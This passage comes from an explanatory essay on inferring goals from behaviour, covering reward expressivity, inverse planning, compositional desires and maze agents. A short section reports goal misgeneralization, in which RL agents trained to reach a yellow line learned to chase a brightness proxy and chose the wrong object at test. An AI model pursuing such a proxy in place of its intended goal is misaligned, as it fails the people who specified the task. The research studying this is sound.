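| Separate weight for each combination | 1,024 | All |
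| Kernel | One for each observed option | Depends on the kernel |
| Neural network | Depends on its size | All, if it is large enough |

A kernel is a formula for how similar two options are. The model calculates an option's value by multiplying its similarity to each observed option by a learned number and adding up the results. For example, the modeller might count the features that two options both have, add one, and square the result. The model can then represent the same values as one with all the pairwise products of features, but the modeller doesn't have to list the products. The number of unknowns depends on the length of the record, not the number of products. But the modeller has to choose the similarity formula, which raises the same difficulty as choosing one for LESS.

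With a neural network, the modeller does not have to guess which combinations of features matter. However, the fitting problem no longer has a single peak, and the network's weights are hard to interpret. The benefit also depends on the task. On Google Maps, a network helped with probabilities much more than with the choice of route.

None of these methods can find an interaction that is missing from the data. Suppose a robot has seen the woman choose at random among black coffee, a glass of milk and an empty tray, but has never offered her coffee with milk. The weighted sum predicts that she will be indifferent to coffee with milk too. Adding the product of coffee and milk as a feature doesn't change this prediction. The product is zero for every tray she has seen, so the data contain no information about its weight, and the usual penalty on large weights sets that weight to zero. A kernel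 or a neural network will also assign a value to coffee with milk, but that value will come from the similarity formula or the details of training, not from anything she did.

Sometimes a better feature removes the need for an interaction. Shi and Knox suggest asking why each objective matters, which in one example turns "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" into "minimise time". If a driver avoids the interstate only at rush hour, a model that counts miles needs a product of road type and time of day, but a model that records the actual trip time may not. This requires one extra measurement instead of dozens of products. It wouldn't help with the coffee, because nothing simpler explains why she wants coffee and milk together.

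### Coffee, then a scone

A reward function adds up steps in much the same way as a weighted sum adds up features. Suppose the woman goes to a café every morning and every afternoon, and orders either a coffee or a scone each time. If each order earns a reward that depends only on the order and the time of day, the value of a day is the sum of two numbers. The four possible days must therefore pass the four-option test:

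V(coffee, scone) + V(scone, coffee) = V(coffee, coffee) + V(scone, scone).

Now suppose that she wants a coffee and then a scone, and that no other day has any value to her. Rewarding a morning coffee and an afternoon scone makes that day the best one. But it also implies preferences among the other three days that she doesn't have, as the fit did for the red cross. Two coffees or two scones now score higher than a scone followed by a coffee.

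If the reward can't depend on the time of day, it can't make her preferred day, a coffee followed by a scone, the best one. Without discounting, the reverse order has the same total. Discounting the afternoon doesn't help, because her preferred day then beats two coffees only if a scone is worth more than a coffee, and beats the reverse order only if a coffee is worth more than a scone.

A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea by imagining a designer, Alice, who wants to write a Markov reward that conveys a task to a learning agent, Bob. Alice may describe the task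 as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of description, the researchers proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward.

The smallest example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and Bob must take each action in exactly one of the states. In the café, this means one coffee and one scone in either order. No reward can make both acceptable days better than both unacceptable ones because, by the equation above, the two pairs always have the same combined total. Abel and colleagues prove this using optimal actions. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is optimal too. Changing the discount factor or the way actions lead to new states doesn't make a suitable reward possible.

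The same thing happens if Alice wants Bob to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Each of the four directions would have to be optimal on every square, so a zigzag would be optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make every policy in a set optimal, and no others, if and only if the set can be described by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. The reward is then 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other.

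No Markov reward makes random play the only optimal policy in rock, paper, scissors, because if all three moves are equally good, always playing rock is optimal too. A Boltzmann-rational player with a reward that values the moves equally would choose evenly among them, but an observer couldn't tell whether the player was randomising on purpose or just didn't care.

Some tasks become possible if the reward only has to rank acceptable days above unacceptable ones. Suppose Alice accepts any day with at least one coffee. No reward can make the three days with coffee equally good and the day with two scones worse, but a reward of 1 for each coffee ranks all three above the fourth. It also ranks two coffees above one. This may not matter to Alice if she only wants Bob to do something acceptable, but it matters to an observer who wants to know how much someone values a second coffee.

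Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is a sum of the rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. Each of Alice's demands, such as "this policy must beat that one", is therefore a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none.

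They used this procedure on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore isn't confined to a few contrived cases, though these results don't show how often it arises in practice, because most human goals aren't random sets of policies.

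They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Watching someone in a second environment can help identify a Markov reward if there is one but, given this result, it might instead reveal that there isn't.

### Five axioms, and what memory repairs

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences between histories, such as a morning coffee followed by an afternoon scone, and between gambles over histories. Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not be circular. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which of them it prefers. If it prefers A to B and B to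 C, some gamble between A and C must be as good as B.

An agent that satisfies these four axioms acts as though it assigned a utility to each history and judged gambles by their average utility. If reward can depend on the whole history, there is always a reward function that represents the agent's preferences. The reward for each step is the change in utility it brings. In the café, an afternoon scone earns 1 if the woman had coffee in the morning and 0 if she didn't.

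A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of gambles, but it amounts to saying that for any step t and any two futures A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step before two futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a discount factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward with such a discount can represent an agent's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold, and their theorem has a computer-checked version.

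Someone who wants one coffee and one scone, in either order, breaks the fifth axiom. For them, an afternoon scone is better than an afternoon coffee by 1 if they had coffee in the morning, and worse by 1 if they had a scone. Multiplying the same difference by two non-negative numbers can't give both 1 and −1.

Discounting does work for "coffee, then a scone". The difference in the afternoon is 1 after a coffee and 0 after a scone, so discounts of 1 and 0 reproduce it. The discount of 0 means that the rest of the day counts for nothing after a morning scone. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that some rational preferences need a multiplier for later rewards as well as the reward itself. According to the paper, IRL may give inadequate results unless we are sure that the agent's preferences satisfy a further axiom, additivity, which makes the multiplier unnecessary.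 Most IRL methods, including those in the taxi studies, don't allow for a multiplier that depends on what the agent has just done.

Adding memory to the state fixes violations of the fifth axiom. If the café's afternoon state records what the woman had in the morning, the reward can be 1 for a scone after a coffee, 1 for a coffee after a scone, and 0 otherwise. The reward still depends only on the current state and action, because the state now includes the relevant history.

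This is the same remedy as adding a product to the feature list, and it can make the model just as large. After ten visits with two possible orders each, there are 1,024 possible histories. A particular goal usually requires remembering far less. For "coffee, then a scone", the state only has to record whether she has had her coffee yet.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares several languages for writing such goals. Temporal logic adds operators such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, where events move the agent between stages and the reward depends on the stage. Reward-producing programs are more flexible still. Abel and Ho point out that two ways of writing the same goal can differ in how easy they make planning, combining goals or generalising. For example, a Markov reward allows fast planning, but "coffee,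 then a scone" is easier to read and reuse than a table of rewards for states with memory. These languages also give an observer a manageable list of structured goals to consider.

An observer who leaves out the memory can misread the woman's choices. Suppose she wants one of each, starts with a coffee on half of all days, and gets the afternoon order right 88% of the time. She then orders coffee on half of all afternoons. An observer who doesn't record the mornings will conclude that she doesn't care what she has or that she chooses at random. Recording the mornings would reveal the pattern, but the observer would first have to suspect that they matter. Each extra state also adds another potential that her choices can't determine.

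### When the total matters but not in proportion

Some goals depend on a total without being proportional to it. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that assigns three workers to three jobs involving toxic substances. In their model, harm rises slowly at low doses, then steeply, and finally levels off. The most toxic job exposes the most skilled worker to about 17.5 units a day, the next most skilled to 28, and the least skilled to 56. Harm from a single day's exposure reaches half its maximum at 25 units, and harm from a month's exposure at 400.

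If only daily harm matters, the most skilled worker should always do the toxic job. But 30 days of it add up to 525 units, so a manager who cares about monthly totals should give someone else a turn, even though the next worker will get more than 25 units on those days. A manager who looks only at long-run averages might accept another schedule. For example, 600 units every other month average 300, which looks fairly safe, but the worker gets well over 400 in half of all months. Mertens and colleagues found that these three ways of measuring harm lead to different schedules, and that considering all three together leads to a fourth. If harm were proportional to dose, all of them would lead to the same schedule.

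A weighted sum can represent daily harm, because the modeller can make harm a feature of each day. But monthly harm isn't the sum of separate daily amounts, because the same job does more damage to a worker whose dose is already near the steep part of the curve. The state therefore has to record each worker's dose so far. Without that record, an observer who saw the manager take the skilled worker off the toxic job after three weeks might think the manager had made a mistake.

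Some preferences can't be represented even by a reward that depends on the whole history. Suppose a woman wants as much enjoyment as possible from her coffee, but wants her caffeine to average no more than 1 unit a day. A strong coffee gives 2 units of enjoyment and 2 of caffeine, while a decaf gives 1 unit of enjoyment and no caffeine. She prefers a decaf every day to a strong coffee every day, because the strong coffee breaks her limit. But tossing a coin between them each day gives 1.5 units of enjoyment on average and just meets the limit, so she prefers that to either. A history-dependent reward would still rank gambles by their average utility, so the coin toss would fall between the two drinks and couldn't beat both. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average can break the axiom about mixing two gambles with a third.

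Another approach is to keep several totals separate instead of adding them together. For example, a day with one coffee and one scone in either order is a day when the coffee total and the scone total are both at least one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra freedom violates at least one of their axioms. It also complicates inference, because the observer has to work out how large the agent requires each total to be, and can't use the Boltzmann rule to predict the agent's mistakes until the totals are combined into a single value.

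## Observers inferring goals joined by "and", "or" and "then"

An observer who suspects that someone wants a coffee and then a scone can add that sequence to the list of candidate goals and score it like any other, using the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule. The observer doesn't have to approximate the goal with weights on features. Psychologists call this kind of inference inverse planning, because the observer reasons backwards from actions to the plan and goal behind them. They use it mainly to describe how people interpret one another.

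### Guessing where a figure is heading

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a dot crossing a small maze. They told the 16 participants in the first experiment that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some mazes. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was.

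The model applies the Boltzmann rule to the long-run value of each step, as in the earlier example of a figure on a line, with a penalty equal to the step's length. If the figure walks round a wall when a gap in it was the quickest way to B, the detour counts against B as the goal. The same steps would be sensible for someone heading to B if the wall had no gap. Like the model, participants thought B less likely when the figure had ignored a gap.

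Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the observer. The single-goal version assumes the figure never changes its destination, while the changing-goal version allows a switch after any step. The subgoal version allows the figure to visit one other place on the way, so its goal can have the form "X, then A". The simplest version uses only the figure's latest step.

The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's judgements in three experiments. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the figure's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched a figure complete up to four trips, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

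| Observer's model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the version that used only the latest step did almost as well as any other, because all four versions agreed about most of the paths. They differed mainly when the latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well but the earlier steps did not. In the third experiment, the changing-goal version treated a detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes on the next trip.

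In the first experiment, the single-goal version fitted people's judgements best at β = 0.5, and the changing-goal version at β = 2. The single-goal version could explain a detour only as noise. Its low β is a sign that it lacks a kind of goal, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot treated a low β as a sign of a missing feature.

A goal with enough subgoals can fit any path, since the observer can add another stop wherever the path bends. A prior that favours simple goals guards against this. Suppose a woman walks home past a bakery, which adds two minutes to her trip. If she only wants to get home and each minute is worth −1, she takes this detour 12% of the time at β = 1. If she wants to buy bread and then go home, she always takes it. An observer who initially thinks the second goal is a hundredth as likely as the first gives it a probability of 8% after one such walk, 41% after two and 86%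 after three. If the detour added four minutes, the probability would be 36% after one walk and 97% after two. People in the third experiment likewise became more confident of a subgoal when the detour was longer and when the figure repeated it.

### A grammar of desires

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, extended inverse planning to goals of any length. Their grammar starts with simple goals, such as reaching a place, and joins them with "and", "or" and "then". It can also join the results to form desires such as "coffee and milk, or just tea, and then a scone". As with coffee and milk in the previous section, the value of such a goal is usually not a sum over its parts.

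Each desire has a prior probability that falls with its length. The model then lists every ordered sequence of simple goals that would fulfil the desire. The breakfast example has three: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, and milk then coffee then scone. The agent chooses among them with probability

P(sequence) ∝ exp(β[reward − travel cost]),

and carries out the chosen sequence as efficiently as it can. To infer the desire, the observer adds up the probability of the observed actions over all the sequences that would fulfil it, then multiplies by the prior.

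The choice rule is the same as before, but there is no weighted sum over features, and only the travel costs still add up step by step. The list contains only sequences that fulfil the desire. Each earns the whole reward, so the reward cancels out of the choice probabilities. The observer can therefore infer what the agent wants, but not how much it wants it.

In one trial, A and C are equally close to a figure's starting point, and the figure visits A and then C. The desire "A then C" predicts this order with certainty. "A and C" allows either order, and since the two routes are equally long, it predicts each with probability one half, whatever β is. If both desires have the same prior, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "A then C". If the figure does the same on a second day, the odds rise to 4 to 1. A single trip in the opposite order would rule out "A then C".

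The table adds "(A or B) then C", which also predicts the observed order half the time if the route that starts at B is equally long. The assumed prior halves with each extra symbol, where each place or connective counts as one symbol. The last column is for a simpler model that checks only whether the behaviour fulfils the desire and ignores how the agent chose among the alternatives.

| Desire | Symbols | After one day | After two days | Simpler model, either day |
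|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 3 | 62% | 76% | 44% |
| A and C | 3 | 31% | 19% | 44% |
| (A or B) then C | 5 | 8% | 5% | 11% |

Participants also favoured "A then C", and more strongly after seeing the same trip twice.

When one order is longer, β does matter, and taking the longer route is much stronger evidence that the order matters to the figure. Suppose that visiting C first adds two steps. At β = 1, a figure that wants both in any order goes to A first 88% of the time. Seeing it go to A first therefore favours "A then C" over "A and C" by only 1.1 to 1, while seeing it go to C first favours "C then A" over "A and C" by 8.4 to 1.

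Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested the model on 33 people recruited online. In each of 19 trials, participants saw a figure's path among three places, on one day or two, and rated three possible desires from 0 to 10. The full model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the simpler model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.009 to 0.18, so the choice model probably helps, but it's unclear by how much.

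Both models used the grammar, so the experiment is weaker evidence for it. The three desires in each trial were the ones with the highest probability under the full model, and participants couldn't suggest others. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues also didn't test a model with a linear reward, such as a separate number for each place visited. That model would be unable to distinguish two equally long orders, so it couldn't explain why people became more confident of "A then C" after a repeat. Nobody knows how much worse it would have done over all 19 trials.

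A later master's thesis, *Compositional desires as compositional programs* (Velez-Ginorio, 2021), instead drew the candidate desires from each model's top-ranked desires. It reports correlations of 0.91 and 0.71 for what appears to be the same experiment. The thesis adds two experiments, with 30 people each, in which the figure stops before reaching its last destination. In one, people judged what the figure wanted, and their judgments correlated at 0.96 with the full model and 0.50 with a model that ignored travel costs. In the other, people judged how to maintain a factory from a worker's route between machines, and the correlations were 0.96 and 0.06. Travel costs matter more here because an unfinished route is compatible with several desires, and often only the direction of the last few steps distinguishes them.

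### Goals written as programs

Some goals need more than "and", "or" and "then", such as throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) express such goals as short programs that take a record of someone's actions and return a score. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games into a formal language with expressions for relations between objects, timing and scoring. People often reused the same structures. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, although half of the 126 structures appeared only once.

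That study modelled how people invent goals, not how they infer them. Davidson and colleagues judge how human-like a program is by a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size and whether any of its conditions are redundant. The sum measures how plausible a goal is, not how valuable an outcome is, so an observer could use something similar as a prior. In a test with 100 raters, generated games that resembled human-made games in their general make-up scored about as well as those games on all seven qualities, including fun and human likeness. The raters found games from unexplored parts of the space less human-like.

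In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues built a simpler game to study inference. The player launches a ball among bins, conveyor belts and portals. Players invented 394 usable goals and recorded attempts at them. One player awarded 5 points for lifting the ball over the conveyor belts without hitting a portal, 10 for landing it in the top bin and −5 for hitting the portal.

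The score for that goal is still a sum, but the program defines the events it sums over, one of which is a sequence. In effect, the programming language supplies the features. Programs can also make one part of the score depend on another or take the larger of two scores.

A launch has only two settings, power and angle, so the researchers could simulate all 36,000 combinations and score each one under each candidate goal. They blurred the scores slightly, so that near misses earned some credit, and applied a Boltzmann rule with a fitted β of about 0.8 on their normalised scale. The model multiplies the probabilities of a player's shots under each goal and picks the goal with the highest product.

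Davidson and colleagues tested the model on 354 of the goals by having it choose the correct one from two to eight candidates. It did better than chance for every number of candidates, and on all ten versions of the game when it had four, but it still made many mistakes. For goals not used in the fitting, the average log-probability of a player's shot was −9.61, compared with −10.49 under random choice, so the actual shot was typically only about 2.4 times as likely under the model as under random choice. This may be partly because people sometimes demonstrate a range of outcomes on purpose, which a Boltzmann rule treats as error.

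### A robot that infers the task

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to propose candidate goals when nobody has written a list of them for the robot. A person demonstrates a task one to three times by controlling a robot arm. The vision-language model then writes Python programs that might describe the task, such as putting the utensils upright in a pot, in order of size. Given a new scene, such a program picks out the relevant objects and gives a planner the goals, their order and any constraints.

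To score each program, the method applies the Boltzmann rule twice. The demonstrator first chooses a plan, such as putting a mug straight on a coaster or pulling the coaster closer beforehand, and then a particular movement. The cost of a plan is

F = −(1/β) log[average of exp(−β × cost)],

where the average runs over sampled movements and a failed movement counts as zero. This resembles the value of a group of options in nested logit, with an average in place of the sum. Suppose every movement under a reliable plan costs 2, while only a tenth of the movements under a risky plan succeed, each at a cost of 1. At β = 1, F is 2 for the reliable plan and 3.3 for the risky one. If β is also 1 for the choice of plan, the demonstrator picks the reliable plan 79% of the time, even though the risky one includes the cheapest movement.

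The method also has to favour specific programs. If only one in a hundred efficient ways of putting the mug on the coaster keeps it upright, a demonstration that keeps it upright favours "on the coaster, upright throughout" over "on the coaster" by about 100 to 1. "A then C" had an advantage over "A and C" for the same reason. After each round, the vision-language model proposes improvements based on which programs scored well.

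Zandonati and colleagues compared this with a version that had no planner to score the programs and relied only on the vision-language model's own reasoning. The table gives the percentage of new scenes in which the inferred program led to the right behaviour, excluding physical failures such as dropped objects.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
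| Simulated, spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Simulated, with counting and conditions | 3 | 24% | 14% |
| Real robot arm | 3 | 57% | 10% |

The simulations covered 35 tasks, but the robot arm was tested on only four. The full method found the right program for three of those four, even from a single demonstration, and the other versions found none. The robot arm's success rate was 42% after one demonstration and improved with more.

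These results are good evidence for checking a proposed goal against what a sensible planner would do, but they don't support the exponential in particular, since another rule that penalised inefficient behaviour might work just as well.

### The cost of considering more goals

A grammar gives the observer far more candidates than a list of places does. Three places and three connectives produce 27 desires that mention two places, 486 that mention three and 10,935 that mention four. Some of these mean the same thing, such as "A and B" and "B and A", but the number of distinct desires still grows quickly.

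As desires get longer, the prior has to fall faster than the number of candidates rises. If it only halves with each extra symbol, as in the earlier table, the 486 three-place desires together have 4.5 times the prior probability of the 27 two-place ones, and still longer desires outweigh both. To favour short desires overall, the observer has to divide the prior by at least about six for each extra symbol, or limit the length of desires, as Velez-Ginorio's thesis does.

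Exact inference also takes time in proportion to the number of goals, because the observer has to work out a plan for each. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied how people cope with this. Their 100 participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling, in scenes where the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words.

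The researchers' model evaluates only a few words at a time. It generates words that would complete what is already on the stack, then uses a Boltzmann rule to discard those that don't fit the person's moves. If the stack reads "ink", for example, the model generates "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because anyone spelling it would want the "p" free.

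This model matched people's guesses slightly better than exact inference over every word. Its overlap with their guesses was between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference, where 1 would be a perfect match. It did best with two new proposals per step, and like the participants, it sometimes kept favouring a word that the early moves had misleadingly suggested. Any observer that saves work by scoring only proposed goals, including the robot, will miss the right goal if it is never proposed.

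Inferring goals that depend on history takes more computation. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) adapts maximum-entropy IRL to such goals by replacing the sum of state rewards with a specification that a whole trajectory either meets or fails. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) extends the approach to environments with random outcomes. According to the paper, a naive version takes time that grows exponentially with episode length.

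The conclusions also depend on how the grammar expresses each goal. In the thesis, Velez-Ginorio defines "A and C" as shorthand for "(A then C) or (C then A)", which has seven symbols instead of three. An observer who counted all seven, and halved the prior for each extra symbol, would initially consider "A then C" 16 times as likely as "A and C". After seeing the figure visit A and then C once, this observer would put the odds at 32 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for an observer who counted the shorthand as three symbols.

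A grammar can also lack a word that the observer needs. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest that people probably also use "if" and "not" when thinking about what others want. Suppose a woman buys tea only if the café has no coffee. An observer who has only "and", "or" and "then" would infer that she wants tea or coffee, and would think she was making a mistake whenever she walked past a nearby tea stall to reach the coffee.

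## Maze agents whose values were fitted feature by feature

Researchers can know an artificial agent's whole training history and can train more agents to check an inference. They seldom know as much about how a person came to want something. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 neural networks to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then measured which objects each one preferred. They tried to predict these preferences from the training alone, using the Boltzmann rule and a weighted sum of colours and shapes. They also fitted models without the weighted sum, so their results show roughly how much error each of the two assumptions causes.

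### The mazes and the choices

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a picture and moves one square at a time. Its network has 4.8 million parameters. The training goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and others on one goal and then another. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that wasn't the goal.

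For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour, green, and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, that no agent had seen in training. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs. They tested every agent on every pair and recorded how often it reached the first object, the second, or neither.

### One score for each object

Brown and Young gave each object its own score for each agent before bringing in features. They used the Elo scale from chess ratings, on which the odds of picking one object over another rise tenfold for every 400 points by which its score is higher. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.0058 per point. They treated "neither" as another object, with its score fixed at zero.

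Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of pairs held out of the fit. This result depends only on how the scores rank the objects. Predicting the percentages is a stricter test, and the predictions were off by 9.2 points on average. Some of that error is chance, because each observed percentage comes from a limited number of mazes, but none of it comes from the feature list.

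One possible source of error is that agents sometimes reach an object by accident. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an agent trained to reach a yellow line into a 5-by-5 maze that also contained an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent with this accident rate picks its goal about 80% of the time, whether the alternative is slightly worse or worthless. Accidents are probably rarer in Brown and Young's mazes, which are larger.

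Agents can also get stuck before reaching any object. Suppose an agent reaches a red cross in 81% of mazes where the cross is the only object. If the maze contains two red crosses, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the agent will fail to reach either one 11% of the time, down from 19% with one cross. But if the agent fails because it can't find its way through certain mazes, a second cross may not help, and the figure could stay near 19%, just as adding a second bus doesn't reduce the car's share in the red-bus problem.

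### From training goals to values

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is

V = φ · Sw.

Here φ marks which of the ten colours and shapes the object has, w is the list of ten numbers, and S is a ten-by-ten table shared by all agents. Multiplying S by w gives one weight for each colour and shape, and the object's value is the sum of the weights for the features it has. The table determines how quickly training changes each weight and how much training on one feature affects the others.

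If the goal is the only object in the maze and has value v, the simulated agent reaches it with probability P = exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)). The simulation repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that most quickly increases

P + τ × (entropy of P),

where τ (tau) controls how much randomness remains after training. The slope of this expression is zero when log[P/(1 − P)] = 1/τ, so training stops once the goal is worth 1/τ. This is the maximum-entropy argument for the Boltzmann rule again, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and β = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a trained goal is worth 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches it 81% of the time.

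Many settings of w give the goal a value of 1/τ. Together they form a flat surface called a hyperplane. Training moves w to the nearest point on that surface, which mathematicians call a projection. A second stage of training then projects the result onto the second goal's hyperplane. In each stage, the value of any object x changes by

[K(x, g) / K(g, g)] × [1/τ − V(g)],

where g is the current goal and V(g) is its value before the stage begins. To calculate K(x, g), the observer takes each feature of x with each feature of g, looks up the pair in the table SSᵀ, and adds the entries. An object therefore gains the most value when it resembles the goal and the goal still has a lot of value to gain. With a distractor in the maze, training also pushes down the value of the distractor's features, and the observer has to run the simulation instead of using this formula.

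Consider an agent trained only on a red cross, and suppose that w starts at zero. Brown and Young's fitted SSᵀ includes these entries:

| | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 |
| Blue | −0.477 | −0.125 |
| Ring | 0.449 | −1.456 |

The four entries for the red cross paired with itself add up to 12.57. The entries for a blue cross and the red cross add up to 7.87, so the blue cross is worth 7.87/12.57 × 1.43, or 0.90. The entries for a red ring and the red cross add up to 3.10, so the red ring is worth 0.35. When the agent reaches either the blue cross or the red ring, it reaches the blue cross about 63% of the time. Shape matters more than colour here because the cross entry is nearly twice the red one.

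The starting point also matters. Brown and Young fitted it too, using a single number w₀ for every entry in w, and got −0.372, so all objects have negative values before training. From there, the same calculation gives 0.57 for the blue cross and −1.34 for the red ring, and the agent picks the cross 87% of the time.

### What the first stage leaves behind

Agents trained in two stages usually kept some of what they had learned in the first, an effect that Brown and Young call value persistence. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young checked for this effect across all their agents by comparing training histories that differed in only one feature of the first goal.

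The projection formula predicts this. If w starts at zero, the blue diamond is worth 1.43 after the first stage and still 1.30 after the second. For an agent trained only on the red cross, the diamond is worth −0.12. The second stage has no blue diamonds, so the agent never loses reward by going after them.

When the two goals share a feature, the first stage also affects what the agent learns in the second. After training on a red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.60, mostly because of its colour, and so has less to learn about crosses. The next table applies the formula to four training histories, with w starting at zero.

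| Training | Value of blue cross | Value of red ring | Picks blue cross, w₀ = 0 | Picks blue cross, fitted w₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.90 | 0.35 | 63% | 87% |
| Red diamond | −0.24 | 0.68 | 29% | 23% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.28 | 0.88 | 35% | 35% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.73 | 0.83 | 47% | 60% |

The real agents showed the same pattern. Repeating a feature strengthened its value and weakened the value of whatever was new in the second goal. Agents often valued a cross much less if it came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals had nothing in common.

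Developers also train language models in stages, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and continuing with preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour better answers over worse ones. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning set these stances early, and preference optimisation usually changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. Preference optimisation did change the models' stances when the paired answers expressed clearly different values.

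In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove political preferences they had trained into a model. They fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, using a different mixture of the two parties' answers for each copy. The copies ranged from always siding with Republicans to nearly always siding with Democrats. More fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed the preference in every copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on an even mixture barely changed the copies' preferences, and removing an extreme preference this way required a clear majority of answers from the other party.

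For some copies, no mixture worked when the training included a third method, GRPO. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the model's own sampled answers, and there are few such differences when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation for a related result.

The projection formula fits the fine-tuning result, because training on the same questions again would reset the same weights. It doesn't explain why DPO left so much of the old preference in place. How much of the old preference persists therefore seems to depend on the training method, and Brown and Young used only one method.

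### Shape, colour and chance

Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. When the researchers replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. These agents' training differed only in the random seed, which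 sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on.

Many of these agents were apparently looking for brightness in one grid rather than a colour or shape as people see them. An observer who listed only "yellow" and "line" as features would have left out the feature that mattered.

Brown and Young avoid this confusion because their red, green and blue objects each use a single grid, but they trained each agent with only one seed. Their averages over many agents are fairly reliable because, as they point out, chance differences should mostly cancel out, but conclusions about a single agent are less reliable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one of them navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

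### What the weighted sum costs

Brown and Young measured each model's error, or loss, by the KL divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of the three outcomes. The table gives the average loss over all agents and pairs.

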